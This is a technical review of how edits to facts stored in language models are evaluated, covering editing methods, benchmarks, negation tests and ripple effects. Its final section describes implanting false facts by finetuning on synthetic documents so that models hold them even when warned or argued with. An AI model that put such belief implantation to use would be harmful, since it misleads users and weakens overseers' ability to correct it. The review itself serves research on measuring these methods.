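*The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measures how much the usual scoring inflates success rates. It uses QAEdit, a set of 19,249 questions drawn from three ordinary question-answering datasets, to test six editing methods on three models with 7 or 8 billion weights. Each edit was made on a fresh copy of the model. With the usual scoring, success averaged about 96%. When the models wrote their own answers and another model graded them, success averaged 38.5% for Llama 2 7B and 38.9% across all three models.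 Harder questions explain little of the drop, because the same change in scoring also cut success to 43.8% on ZsRE and 55.7% on CounterFact.

The average makes the older methods look worse than they were. GRACE and WISE, which add a side memory, scored 1.2% and 21.6% on Llama 2 7B, while the other four methods averaged 52.0%. The best QAEdit result was 69.1%, for ROME on Llama 3 8B.

Yang and colleagues then changed the scoring one step at a time, testing Llama 3 8B on 3,000 of the questions. Each row below includes the changes from the rows above it. FT-M is a form of fine-tuning.

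| Scoring | ROME | MEMIT | FT-M | GRACE | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual scoring | 98.5 | 96.5 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 90.8 |
| Add instructions before the question | 93.0 | 90.7 | 93.7 | 41.2 | 83.8 |
| Stop teacher forcing | 85.1 | 78.6 | 80.0 | 3.6 | 59.2 |
| Have a model grade the answer | 78.3 | 70.4 | 75.1 | 0.3 | 48.2 |
| Let the output run to a natural stop | 55.6 | 52.9 | 52.8 | 0.0 | 10.8 |

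ROME lost 42.9 points in all, 22.7 of them from the last change. Without the added instructions, the effects of the changes differed more. Ending teacher forcing then lowered ROME's score by only 1.8 points, while letting the output run lowered it by 47.6.

An edit can succeed even when the model adds the extra text. One edited model correctly named Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen as the first winner of the physics Nobel, but then kept repeating the name. Another gave a confused answer when asked when April Fools' Day ends at noon, writing "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd". Gu and colleagues, who follow Yang and colleagues' grading format, tell the grader to reject repeated answers, so ROME's 55.6% is a fair estimate of how often a user would get a clean answer. Its 78.3% is closer to how often the edit put the right answer first.

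For a long time, researchers usually tested edited models with teacher forcing. *Benchmarking and Rethinking Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (He, Song and colleagues, 2025) reviews the original evaluations of 12 methods and lists only one as having used free generation. In the paper's own tests, which used free generation, methods that change the weights performed poorly. A simple system that looked up the new fact and added it to the prompt did better in every setting.

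Yang and colleagues also made 1,000 edits in a row, one fact at a time, and average success fell to 9.3%. They say this average excludes FT-M, but their table gives 9.3% only with FT-M included, and about 3% without it. FT-M kept 40.5% of its edits but ruined most answers to unrelated questions, while GRACE preserved all the unrelated answers but almost none of the edits.

The collapse does not extend to every method. The study did not include AlphaEdit, which scored 78.0% when Gu and colleagues inserted 1,000 facts and then tested the model with free generation. However, their test used ZsRE and did not exclude questions the model could already answer.

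### Was the model wrong before the edit?

An edit can only correct an answer that was wrong. If a model already answers some of the test questions correctly, an editor that does nothing gets credit for them. Let *u* be the share of correct answers before editing and *s* the share afterwards. If no edit spoils a correct answer, the success rate on the questions that needed correcting is

(*s* − *u*) / (1 − *u*)

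In Gu and colleagues' test, *u* was 18.1%. AlphaEdit's 78.0% then becomes 73.1%, and UltraEdit's 58.5% becomes 49.3%.

QAEdit doesn't need this correction because it scores only questions that the unedited model got wrong, between 10,213 and 12,715 depending on the model. For the run of 1,000 edits, Yang and colleagues chose questions that all three models had got wrong.

A test that replaces a true fact with a false one needs to check that the model had learned the true fact before the edit. Otherwise, the edit had no learned association to overcome.

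### Asking what the answer is not

One CounterFact edit changes the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux to English. An edited model then completes "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" with "English", as intended. In *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) added "not" to the end of the prompt, and the model still answered "English".

They tested nine locate-then-edit methods on four datasets, using Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They also tried writing the negated sentence into the model, which gives four combinations of edit and question. The table shows how often Llama's output exactly matched the edit's target ("English" in the example) after editing with AlphaEdit.

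| Edit | Question | CounterFact | ZsRE | MQuAKE | WikiCounterfact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "is English" | "is" | 95.6% | 94.2% | 91.4% | 65.4% |
| "is English" | "is not" | 73.1% | 87.5% | 53.4% | 4.2% |
| "is not English" | "is not" | 96.0% | 93.6% | 89.8% | 64.2% |
| "is not English" | "is" | 83.0% | 86.8% | 73.2% | 36.2% |

If the model had taken in the meaning of the edit, the second and fourth rows should be close to zero. With Llama, the nine methods produced the target after "is not" in 52.4% to 88.6% of cases on three of the four datasets, but in only 4.2% to 8.2% on WikiCounterfact. Qwen's rates on WikiCounterfact were also low, at 2.2% to 14.8%. Liu and colleagues' claim that all nine methods collapse entirely on all four datasets is therefore too strong.

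The way these methods work explains much of the result. The edited layers act at "Darrieux", which comes before "is" or "is not", so the edit has the same effect there in both cases, favouring "English". Only the processing of later tokens can take "not" into account. Editing the model with the negated sentence doesn't help, because the search for the new value still raises the probability of "English" as the next word.

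### Is negation a fair test?

An edited model's handling of negated sentences should be judged against that of unedited models, but Liu and colleagues give no score for unedited models. If an unedited model completed "The capital of France is not" with "Paris" 73% of the time, an edited fact that behaved the same way would be no worse than a fact learned in training.

Some unedited models handle negation badly. In the experiments on Poland's capital, adding "not" to the false statement had almost no effect on Pythia-160M but a large effect on Pythia-12B. Those prompts supplied a negated statement instead of asking the model to finish one, so they are only a rough guide. Llama's low rates on WikiCounterfact suggest that it can respond to "not" even after editing, so a general inability to process the word is unlikely to explain the high rates on the other datasets.

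Another weakness of the test is that "is not" has no single correct continuation, and "not English but French" is a natural phrase even for a model that knows the true answer. Each model had also received 2,000 edits, in batches of 100, so the results may not apply to a single edit.

Questions about other properties of the edited subject, such as Darrieux's profession, give clearer evidence because they have correct answers and an unedited baseline. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked edited models questions of this kind in *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization*. After MEMIT edits, three models gave the edit's new answer a higher probability than the correct one in 70% to 75% of cases. Before editing, the rates were 2.2% for Llama 3.1 8B and 2.4% for Mistral 7B. When the question asked about the same property of another subject, the rate after editing was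 only 18% to 21%. These results suggest that MEMIT ties the new answer to the subject's name more than to the fact.

### The comparison with adversarial attacks

Liu and colleagues compare editing to an adversarial attack, such as adding faint noise to a picture of a panda until an image classifier labels it a gibbon. Both procedures search for a small change that produces a chosen output, and either can succeed through a change that has nothing to do with meaning. The researchers argue that this problem is intrinsic to precise editing.

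The analogy describes the objective well, but it doesn't show that every edit has to work like an attack. Ye and colleagues trace part of the problem to the learning rate used in the search for the new vector, which most locate-then-edit methods set to 0.5, following ROME and MEMIT. Such large steps push the vector far outside the range the model normally produces, and rescaling brings it only partly back.

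Reducing the rate to 0.01 gave vectors of normal size. With this single change, MEMIT outperformed MEMIT-LTI, a variant designed to reduce overfitting, on every measure in Ye and colleagues' comparison. The negation study included MEMIT-LTI but not the retuned MEMIT. Repeating the study with the lower rate would show how much of the failure comes from the higher rate rather than the approach.

### When the answer is not the edited word

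When the correct answer to a test is "English", an edit can pass just by making the model more likely to produce that word. Liu and colleagues avoided this problem by asking models whether "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is English" is true or false. They excluded statements that a model called true both before and after editing, so the score mostly counts cases where the model changed its answer.

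After editing with AlphaEdit, Llama labelled as true 76.5% of the statements from CounterFact, 70.9% from ZsRE, 65.8% from WikiCounterfact and 33.5% from MQuAKE. Qwen's rates were much lower, between 16.8% and 47.3%. Liu and colleagues take the gap between these scores and ordinary efficacy as further evidence of shortcuts. But the Llama results also show that an edit trained only to promote one answer often changes whether the model labels a whole statement true.

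The test lacks a control, because "true" is the right response to every statement. A damaged model that called everything true would score 100%. The result for an editing method called EMMET looks suspicious for this reason. After EMMET's edits, Qwen called 74.1% of the MQuAKE statements true but produced only 38.2% of the new answers when asked directly. The other eight methods scored below 17% on the true-or-false test. Adding false statements, such as "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is German", would have exposed a model that agrees with everything.

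In Gu and colleagues' multiple-choice test, the model also answers with a letter rather than the edited word. They call it "surface compliance" when a model writes the new answer in free text but chooses the old one from a list. They write that two of the three editing methods did worse on this test than no editing, but in their table those two score slightly above the unedited model.

AlphaEdit did far better than either, and it also had the highest true-or-false score with Llama on three of the four datasets. Both tests therefore show that some edits carry over to answers that the editing never trained. But even AlphaEdit's changes were hard to revise. When Gu and colleagues replaced the 1,000 new facts with false ones and then restored them, the model chose the restored answers only 56.8% of the time, down from 79.4% after the first edits.

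### What the edited sentence leaves open

Ye and colleagues give a general reason why success on the edited prompt predicts so little about the model's behavior on other text. An edit's objective constrains the model's probabilities only for the text included in that objective. Many different sets of weights make "English" likely after the Darrieux sentence, but they can give different probabilities for almost any other sentence. The editor's choice of layer, the size of its steps and the abilities the model already has determine which set of weights the edit produces.

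They distinguish two ways an edit could affect other answers. In direct generalization, the changed weights immediately produce the right continuation of an unfamiliar prompt. In compositional generalization, the model combines the edited fact with other knowledge, often while writing out its reasoning. Standard tests ask for an immediate continuation of plain text, which gives the model little opportunity to combine facts.

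When Ye and colleagues asked questions in an ordinary chat instead, Qwen3.5 9B edited with ROME averaged 65.8 out of 100 for factual accuracy on multi-step questions. Of its answers, 56.7% got full marks and 24.2% got none. In the plain-text tests, all three of the larger models, edited with either ROME or MEMIT, had given the new answer to other questions about the subject more than half the time.

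This is a good reason to test edited models in the format people use. But the format alone may not explain the difference, because the chat test also changed the scoring and allowed reasoning. The chat test also didn't repeat the questions about the subject's other properties, so a model could do well on it and still give users "English" as Darrieux's occupation.

### Does the old answer survive?

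Whether an edited model should lose the old fact depends on the purpose of the edit. When a country elects a new president, the model should keep the previous president's name but stop giving it as the current president's. If the old answer was private or false, the editor may want it removed entirely.

Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, tested whether an edited model would return to the old answer when they mentioned that answer before the prompt. They repeated its name (for example, "Apple" several times before "Tim Cook is employed by"), added a Wikipedia summary of it, or added a question that mentioned it, such as whether Microsoft created Internet Explorer 10. If the model then gave the old answer, they counted the edit as superficial.

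In Llama 3 8B, this happened in more than 70% of cases after the Wikipedia summary for both PMET and AlphaEdit, and in 35% to 39% after the question. These rates don't apply to edits in general, because Xie and colleagues built the test from facts whose old answers had already resurfaced after a ROME, MEMIT or MEND edit.

Some of the old answers that return after an edit may also come from the prompt rather than from memory. Models often copy a name that has just appeared, so a fair control would put "Google" before the Tim Cook prompt and measure how often the edited model answers "Google". In the ROME-edited Llama, deleting the attention heads that most favoured the old answer reduced its average probability from 57% to 36%. The heads therefore contribute to the old answer, but deleting heads that copy from the prompt could have the same effect.

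The added text can also weaken the edit. Xie and colleagues found that when the prompt began with one of these additions, the early layers showed less support for the new answer at the last token of the subject's name. Text before a name changes the key that the edited layer receives, so the layer may return less of the new value.

Gu and colleagues saw a similar effect in their multiple-choice test. When they added a passage supporting the old answer, the AlphaEdit model chose the new answer only 5.9% of the time, compared with 14.0% for the unedited model. An irrelevant passage reduced the AlphaEdit model's rate only from 79.4% to 69.4%. The edit did not stop the model from following a passage that agreed with its original training, though users often want a model to follow a passage.

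*One Mask to Rule Them All* gives better evidence that old facts remain in the network, because its prompts contain no hint of them. The researchers used a mask, a grid of ones and zeros that keeps some entries of an edited matrix and sets the rest to zero. They trained it on thousands of CounterFact edits to make the old answers more likely than the new ones, while removing few entries and keeping the model's predictions close to the original ones. They then applied the mask to edits of other facts.

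Across GPT-2 XL, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 7B, the old answer was more likely than the new one in 68% to 82% of these unseen edits after masking, up from between 0% and 7% before. The mask removed between 4.5% and 15.3% of the entries in one edited layer.

The old answer could rank above the new one only because the new one was weakened, so this comparison alone does not prove that the old answer was recovered. A stricter test is whether the model's top prediction returned to what it had been before the edit, which happened in 60% to 78% of the unseen cases. The mask had not been trained on those facts, so most of the restored answers probably came from knowledge elsewhere in the network. The training and test facts covered the same ten relations, which may have helped restore some of the answers.

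The result agrees with Baser and colleagues' finding that a trained prefix brought back most of the original answers, and it fits the view that an edit overrides other contributions to an answer without removing them. When the researchers kept the mask in place during editing, ROME's success fell from 98% to 38%, so most of its edits depended on the masked entries. The study covered only ROME and MEMIT, and AlphaEdit may behave differently.

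### A sound test of a single edit

Before making any edits, the researcher must record the unedited model's answers to every question. The researcher then keeps the facts the model gets wrong if the edits are corrections, or the facts it knows if the edits are deliberate falsehoods. Each edit is made to a fresh copy of the model, so that damage from other edits doesn't affect the result. The edited model should answer in its normal chat format, without teacher forcing, and stop on its own.

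If the edit moves the Space Needle from Seattle to Paris, the questions and controls could be:

| What to check | Example | Control |
|---|---|---|
| New answer | "Which city is the Space Needle in?" | The same question before the edit |
| Same fact, different answer word | "True or false: the Space Needle is in Paris" | The same statement with "Rome" |
| Negation | "The Space Needle is not in" | "The Colosseum is not in", for a fact learned in training |
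| Other facts about the subject | "How tall is the Space Needle?" | The same question before the edit |
| Old answer after a hint | "Seattle" repeated before the question | "Rome" repeated before the question |
| Old answer without a hint | A mask or prefix trained on other edits | The same method on facts the model never knew |

The last check matters only if the editor wants to remove the old fact. Multiple-choice questions should be asked with the options in both orders, and the grader should record wrong answers separately from correct answers that are too long. These checks still do not measure belief depth, which is how far the model uses an implanted fact in its reasoning, keeps to it when challenged, and represents it internally as it does genuine knowledge.

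The results also need to show how many facts pass every relevant check, not just the average score on each check. If an editor scores 80% on each of five checks, the share of facts that pass all five could be as high as 80%, if the same facts fail every check, or as low as zero, if a different fifth of the facts fails each check.

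## Whether the consequences of an edited fact follow

In 2023 the footballer Lionel Messi left Paris Saint-Germain for Inter Miami. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, use the move to illustrate ripple effects, the changes in other facts that should, or should not, follow from an edit. Suppose an editor replaces (Lionel Messi, plays for, Paris Saint-Germain) with (Lionel Messi, plays for, Inter Miami). Some other answers should then change, some should stay the same, and some are unclear:

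| Question | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| His club's league | Ligue 1 | Major League Soccer |
| His club's home city | Paris | Miami |
| His club teammates | The Paris squad | The Miami squad |
| His birthplace | Rosario | Rosario |
| His nationality | Argentine | Argentine |
| His previous club | Barcelona | Paris Saint-Germain or Barcelona |
| The country he lives in | France | Probably the United States |

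Messi's previous club depends on whether the edit records a transfer or corrects an error, and the new triple is the same in both cases. If it records a transfer, his previous club is now Paris Saint-Germain. If it corrects an error, he never played in Paris and his previous club is still Barcelona. Cohen and colleagues treat his country of residence as changing with his club, which is likely but doesn't follow from the triple.

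An instruction to change one fact is incomplete unless it specifies which other facts should change too. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how to determine these automatically. The number of affected facts, which they call the severity of an edit, varies widely. Moving Rome from Italy to France affects far more facts than giving the musician Prince a new sibling.

### RippleEdits

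Cohen and colleagues built a benchmark, RippleEdits, from Wikidata, a public database of fact triples. It has 2,000 edits based on recent facts, 1,000 false edits about randomly chosen subjects and 1,000 false edits about popular ones, although the paper's abstract gives a total of 5,000. For 54 relations, they wrote sentence templates and logical rules by hand, then used these to generate six kinds of test question. Applied to Messi, they would look like this:

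| Test | Question | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | Who plays for Inter Miami? | Messi, among others |
| Compositionality I | Which league does Messi's club play in? | Major League Soccer |
| Compositionality II | Which club does Antonela Roccuzzo's husband play for? | Inter Miami |
| Subject aliasing | Which club does Leo Messi play for? | Inter Miami |
| Preservation | Which other team does Messi play for? | Argentina |
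| Relation specificity | Where was Messi born? | Rosario |

The rules leave some cases unclear, and researchers have to choose how to settle them. For example, one rule gives siblings the same mother. If an edit makes Nicholas Carminowe a sibling of Prince, the rule doesn't determine whether Carminowe gets Prince's mother or Prince gets Carminowe's. Cohen and colleagues list Prince's mother among the facts that should stay the same.

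In the 2023 tests, a model could write up to 20 tokens and passed if the answer appeared anywhere in them. Cohen and colleagues scored only edits that had succeeded, and only questions that relied on facts the unedited model knew. Average scores for MEND, ROME and MEMIT ranged from 38% to 66%. Subject aliasing was easy, with scores of at least 86.8%. Logical generalization was much harder for popular subjects. In GPT-J, ROME scored 53.8% on random subjects but only 5.5% on popular ones. In a LLaMA model with 7 billion weights, putting the new fact in the prompt after the words "Imagine that" beat ROME by 29 points on average.

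Cohen and colleagues read 200 cases in which a consequence of a ROME edit failed to follow in the LLaMA model. The model gave the old answer in only 20.5% of them, avoided answering in 45% and gave a different wrong answer in 34.5%.

### MQuAKE and the right baseline

In *MQuAKE*, Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2023) focused on questions that need two to four facts in sequence. They took chains of facts from Wikidata, changed one or more facts in each, and had ChatGPT write three versions of a question about each chain. In one example, the edits make James Watt the creator of the film *WALL-E* and move the headquarters of his employer, the University of Glasgow, to Beijing. If asked where the employer of *WALL-E*'s creator has its headquarters, an edited model should then answer Beijing instead of Emeryville, the home of Pixar. One part of the benchmark has 9,218 false edits like these, and another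 has 1,868 real changes between 2021 and 2023.

Zhong and colleagues kept only chains in which GPT-J could recall every fact separately. The unedited GPT-J still answered only 40.5% of the multi-step questions, even though it needed to get just one of each question's three versions right. After ROME edits, it answered 7.4%, although it recalled every fact in the chain in 84.6% of cases. When the model wrote out its reasoning, it scored 19.9% after editing and 39.5% without editing.

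The score of 7.4% after editing should therefore be compared with the 40.5% before it, not with 100%. Most of the shortfall from a perfect score predated the edit, because GPT-J was poor at combining facts it already knew. If a test reports only the score after editing, readers can't tell this weakness from a failure of the edit.

An unedited model can also score well if it already knows the new facts. *From Fact Overwriting to Knowledge Evolution* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5 7B gave the "new" answer to 60.8% of MQuAKE's two-step questions about real changes before any edit, probably because its training text already covered the changes. Similarly, Park and Jo point out that when a specificity test requires the model to generate the answer, a low score may mean that the model never knew the neighbouring fact.

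The most informative questions are those where, before the edit, the model could combine the original facts and did not already give the new answer. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) checks the first condition by asking the unedited model about each chain of facts in its original form. On the chains that Qwen2.5 7B answered correctly, the model still combined the facts 37% of the time after ordinary fine-tuning on the new fact and 61% of the time after an AlphaEdit edit.

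### Three ways ROME fails on two-step questions

He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions*, tested how the layer at which ROME edits a fact affects a model's answers to two-step questions. They had GPT-J, a 28-layer model, answer MQuAKE questions without writing out its reasoning. In 240 cases they edited the first fact needed, as in the question about the league of Messi's club. In 359 they edited the second, as in the question about the club of Roccuzzo's husband.

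| Layers edited | Two-step questions, first fact edited | Two-step questions, second fact edited | Average | Edited first fact, reworded | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 28.3% | 3.9% | 16.1% | 92.5% | 76.3% |
| 10 | 22.5% | 6.7% | 14.6% | 89.6% | 69.3% |
| 15 | 14.2% | 8.9% | 11.6% | 72.5% | 65.6% |
| 20 | 3.3% | 10.0% | 6.7% | 31.7% | 65.6% |
| 5, 8, 11, 15, 17 and 20 | 23.3% | 39.8% | 31.6% | 97.5% | 17.0% |

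The specificity scores come from a separate test on 100 CounterFact edits.

One failure comes from the order of the steps. To find the league, the network has to identify Inter Miami early enough for later layers to look up where the club plays. An edit at layer 20 supplies the club after most of those layers have run, a problem that He and colleagues call "hopping too late". For the question about Roccuzzo's husband, the network must first identify Messi before it can use the edited fact about him, so an edit at layer 5 probably comes too early, and no single layer suits both questions.

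Edits to late layers also generalize poorly to new wordings. He et al. found that the key under which ROME stores the new fact depends more on wording in deeper layers, so a rephrased question retrieves less of the edit. The average cosine similarity (1 means the same direction) between the keys for an original prompt and a rephrased one fell from about 0.80 at layer 5 to 0.50 at layer 25.

The third failure is that the model gives the edited answer when the question asks for something that follows from it. Asked for the league, for example, it answers "Inter Miami". To measure this, He and colleagues removed the intermediate answer from the model's outputs and recounted the correct final answers. After edits at layer 5, the count rose from 85 to 121, so the intermediate answer had blocked 29.8% of the answers that would otherwise have been right. In the unedited model, it blocked 3.2%.

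Redundant Editing, a proposed remedy, writes the same fact into several layers. It computes each edit separately on the original model, then applies them all together. With six layers, the average score on two-step questions rose from 16.1% to 31.6%. However, specificity fell from 76.3% to 17.0%, and fluency fell from 620.9 to 289.8 as the model's text became very repetitive.

The whole gain came from questions where the second fact was edited. When the first fact was edited, the score fell from 28.3% to 23.3%. The correct answer to a second-fact question is the edited word itself, so a model that produces this word too readily will score higher. The six-layer model seems to do this, since the intermediate answer blocked 55.8% of otherwise correct answers, up from 29.8%. Some of the 15.5 points may therefore reflect a stronger tendency to produce the new word rather than better use of the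 fact.

### When the next step can use the new fact

Shi's results, from November 2026, are the newest on both benchmarks. The table shows accuracy on 213 MQuAKE questions in which the edit changed a fact and the next step relied on something the model had already learned. The edited word is never the correct answer to these questions.

| Method | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
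| No edit, original facts | 54% | 51% | 52% |
| Fine-tuning | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| CaKE | 27% | 34% | 31% |
| AlphaEdit | 53% | 46% | 48% |
| LEGIBLE | 71% | 62% | 63% |

CaKE adds practice questions that require reasoning with the new fact, but here it did no better than fine-tuning. Another method, drawn from work on background stories, trains the model on multi-step questions that the model itself writes. This method reached 34% to 38%. AlphaEdit came close to what the unedited models achieved with their original facts.

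AlphaEdit failed when the edit changed only the second fact, with scores of 9%, 6% and 12%. Its edits act on the vectors at the subject's name, and a question about Roccuzzo's husband doesn't include Messi's name. The 3.9% that ROME scored at layer 5 fits this explanation, as does a result in *SUIT* (2025). In that test, AlphaEdit scored zero on this kind of question in RippleEdits after 100 single edits, but 48.2% when the edited fact came first. The original RippleEdits results fit less well, because ROME averaged 37.7% on such questions in GPT-2.

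Shi argues that fine-tuning fails for a different reason. It teaches the model to output "Inter Miami", but the next step needs an internal representation of the club at the words "Messi's club". To test this on other facts, Shi replaced the edited model's internal state at such a phrase with the unedited model's state when it read "This is about" followed by the new entity's name. In Qwen2.5, this raised accuracy from 21–28%, depending on the editing method, to 54–55%. Inserting the state for the old entity or an unrelated one gave at most 20% in any of the three models. The models could therefore take the next step if they had the right representation.

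Shi's own method, LEGIBLE, trains the model to produce that representation:

loss = *L*(text) + *w*(*L*(read) + *L*(keep))

*L*(read) = ‖*h* − *e*‖² / ‖*e*‖²

The first term is the usual training penalty on sentences stating the new fact. In the second, *h* is the edited model's state at "Messi's club" in one chosen layer, and *e* is the unedited model's state at "Inter Miami" in the same layer. *L*(keep) penalizes changes to the model's states at the equivalent phrases for three other players. The weight *w* is 3.

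On the equivalent questions in RippleEdits, LEGIBLE scored 63%, 49% and 56% on the three models, compared with 30%, 26% and 28% for fine-tuning. The scoring was lenient because an answer passed if the right name appeared anywhere in a short output. When Shi required the name in the first clause and rejected outputs that also gave the old answer or the intermediate one, LEGIBLE's MQuAKE scores fell to between 45% and 53%, still above those of the unedited models, which fell to between 30% and 37%.

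LEGIBLE damaged more neighbouring facts than AlphaEdit. After LEGIBLE, the models still correctly answered between 46% and 66% of the questions they had previously got right about the same relation for other subjects, compared with between 93% and 99% after AlphaEdit. LEGIBLE also adjusts every layer, so its success doesn't show that changing a few weights is enough.

### Predicting which facts will move

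An editor could avoid some damage by knowing beforehand which facts an edit will disturb. Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026), in *CLARE-ty Amid Chaos*, predict this from how similarly the unedited model represents two facts. Their measure, CLaRE, is

CLaRE(*i*, *j*) = cos(*hᵢ*, *hⱼ*)

where *hᵢ* is the state at the last token of the subject in a prompt about fact *i*. They take it from the deepest of the layers that causal tracing links to recall, such as layer 9 in Llama 3 8B. An earlier method, GradSim, compares the gradients of the two facts instead, which takes almost three times as long.

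Baser and colleagues tested CLaRE on 1,000 pairs of facts in each of three models. They edited one fact in each pair and measured how much the model's output scores for the other changed. Across five editing methods, the rank correlation with this change was between 0.80 and 0.92 for CLaRE and between 0.39 and 0.69 for GradSim. A layer-by-layer analysis in the same paper, apparently of the same pairs, gives CLaRE only 0.62 to 0.71 for Llama 3, which is still higher than GradSim's figures for that model. Baser and colleagues chose the pairs to cover a wide range of changes, which tends to produce higher correlations than a random sample would.

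CLaRE predicts how much an edit will affect another fact, but not whether that fact should change. If two prompts both begin with "Messi", the model's state at his name is the same in both, so CLaRE gives his league and his birthplace the same score of 1, although only the league should change. The measure is more useful for finding unexpected damage. In GPT-J, the fact that Kate Winslet is a British citizen had a score above 0.7 with 1,257 of the 11,427 facts in the collection, so anyone editing it would have many others to check.

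### Writing the consequences as further edits

If the consequences of an edit don't follow by themselves, an editor could make those changes too, giving Messi a new league and home city as well as a new club. But Duan, Duan and colleagues (2025) found in *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters* that edits to the same subject interfere with one another. Their benchmark, S2RKE, has 22,064 facts about 4,503 subjects, an average of 4.9 per subject, compared with 1.1 in CounterFact.

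Duan and colleagues ran sequences of edits in which the first and last edits were about either the same subject or different ones. With ROME, MEMIT and PMET, the first edit scored much lower when the last one was about the same subject. Sharing a subject made little difference with fine-tuning, MEND and Knowledge Neurons, but these methods were less effective in general.

The cause lies in the keys. For two facts about one subject, Duan and colleagues found that the cosine similarity between the keys approached 1. Suppose that the keys are identical, with *k* standing for both, and that the edits have different target values, *v*₁ for the club and *v*₂ for the league. A matrix can return only one value for *k*. If ROME makes the edits in sequence, the second one forces

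*W*′*k* = *v*₂

and *v*₁ survives only as far as *v*₂ happens to include it. If MEMIT makes both edits at once, it minimizes

‖*W*′*k* − *v*₁‖² + ‖*W*′*k* − *v*₂‖²

Leaving aside the other stored facts, the best value is the average of *v*₁ and *v*₂, which may not encode either fact clearly. The editor needs a single value that encodes both.

In *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) plan the values together. They first measured the problem in GPT-J with five existing editing methods. On average, the model gave the new answer for 62.5% of the facts that should have changed, but lost the correct answer for 64.7% of the facts that should have stayed the same.

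Their method, JNO, starts with a list of related facts to change and another of facts to preserve. It then chooses a value *vᵢ* for each fact on the first list by minimizing

Σ −log *P*(new answer *i* | *vᵢ*) + α Σ (1 + *dᵢ*)‖*vᵢ* − *Wkᵢ*‖² + β Σ *sᵢⱼ*‖*vᵢ* − *vⱼ*‖²

The first term makes the new answers likely. The second limits how far each value moves, with a tighter limit when the fact's key is close to a preserved fact's key, which makes *dᵢ* large. The third draws two values together when their keys are similar, since *sᵢⱼ* grows as the keys get closer. For several facts about Messi, this favours one value that supports all of them. JNO rejects an edit if the new answers are still too unlikely with the chosen values.

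Huang and colleagues applied 839 RippleEdits edits about popular subjects to Llama 3 8B, ten at a time:

| Test | AlphaEdit | JNO |
|---|---|---|
| The edit itself | 99.2% | 96.2% |
| Logical generalization | 60.5% | 72.1% |
| Two-step questions | 43.2% | 58.2% |
| Relation specificity | 55.7% | 72.4% |
| Preservation | 41.4% | 63.8% |

JNO scored lower on the edit itself because it refused 3.7% of the edits, which counted as failures. Without refusals it reached 98.9%, and it still beat AlphaEdit on the other four tests.

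Huang and colleagues gave every method the related facts to edit as well, so these scores don't show that consequences follow from a single edit. When *SUIT* tested AlphaEdit on single edits about popular subjects, without supplying related facts, it scored only 21.0% on logical generalization. JNO also depends on the quality of its two lists, which it generates from logical rules and existing facts about the subject. In an audit of 600 edits from three datasets, an average of 89.7% had no invalid or conflicting facts among the listed facts that were checked.

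## Editing compared with further training and with full retraining

A developer who has to list the consequences of every edit will probably miss some. Further training could make the list unnecessary, because a model trained on many texts set in a world where the new fact is true may learn the fact and its consequences together.

Slocum and colleagues made the most direct comparison between this approach, synthetic document finetuning, and the alternatives. They implanted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, usually one at a time, using synthetic document finetuning, AlphaEdit and prompting.

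### Belief depth

They judged each method by "belief depth", meaning whether the model used the fact in indirectly related tasks (generality), stuck to it when challenged (robustness) and represented it internally like genuine knowledge. "Belief" here refers to these measurements.

The facts fell into four classes:

| Class | Example | Earlier training |
|---|---|---|
| After the training cut-off | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | Nothing contradicts it |
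| Before the cut-off | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Reports of the real event contradict it |
| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Technical knowledge contradicts it |
| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic science contradicts it |

Each fact started as a several-paragraph description of a world in which it was true. The description gave background, supporting reasons and likely consequences, so it could cover questions that a single sentence leaves open, such as whether a year would still last as long under the new law of gravity.

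For prompting, Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote 20 persuasive system prompts (standing instructions placed before a conversation), and the researchers kept the most effective one. For AlphaEdit, they split the description into single-sentence claims and turned each into an edit. For finetuning, a language model proposed document types, such as news articles and textbooks, then wrote and revised the documents. The researchers trained the model on the resulting 40,000 documents and 40,000 ordinary web pages, using low-rank adapters, which are small matrices added to the existing weights.

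### A cake at 450°F

The tests of generality for the claim that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F included a web page with a recipe and safety rules for commercial kitchens, along with the smart-oven code and the bakery budget. Claude 4 Sonnet judged whether each response fit the false fact or the true one better, and the scores excluded ambiguous responses.

Across the 24 facts, prompted and finetuned models usually applied the false fact in such tasks, except when the fact was egregiously false. AlphaEdit performed poorly, often implanting one aspect or consequence of a fact without the rest.

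In the robustness tests, the finetuned models held to the false fact more firmly than the prompted models did. In one test, the instructions stated that the model had just been finetuned on something false and should answer from common sense. This barely changed the finetuned models' answers but greatly reduced the prompted models' use of the false fact. In another, a second model argued against the fact for four turns. The prompted models often abandoned the fact, while the finetuned models often defended it with details from the implanted story.

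The finetuned models were not just pretending that the fact was true. A model told to pretend did well on direct questions but much worse when told to scrutinize its reasoning.

Longer reasoning made little difference either. Slocum and colleagues repeated the finetuning with Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason before answering, and varied the length of its reasoning up to about 1,200 tokens. One response about cakes described 350°F as common advice but still gave 450°F as the answer. But the models rarely reversed any early conclusion, true or false, so the result may reflect how these models reason more than how strongly the fact was implanted.

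For the internal test, the researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's activations, to separate true general-knowledge statements from false ones. An implanted cake fact passes if the probe classifies the statement with 450°F as true and the one with 350°F as false. Prompting and finetuning both did well outside the egregious class. But the model abandoned prompted facts when challenged, even though they had passed, so passing is weak evidence of a lasting change.

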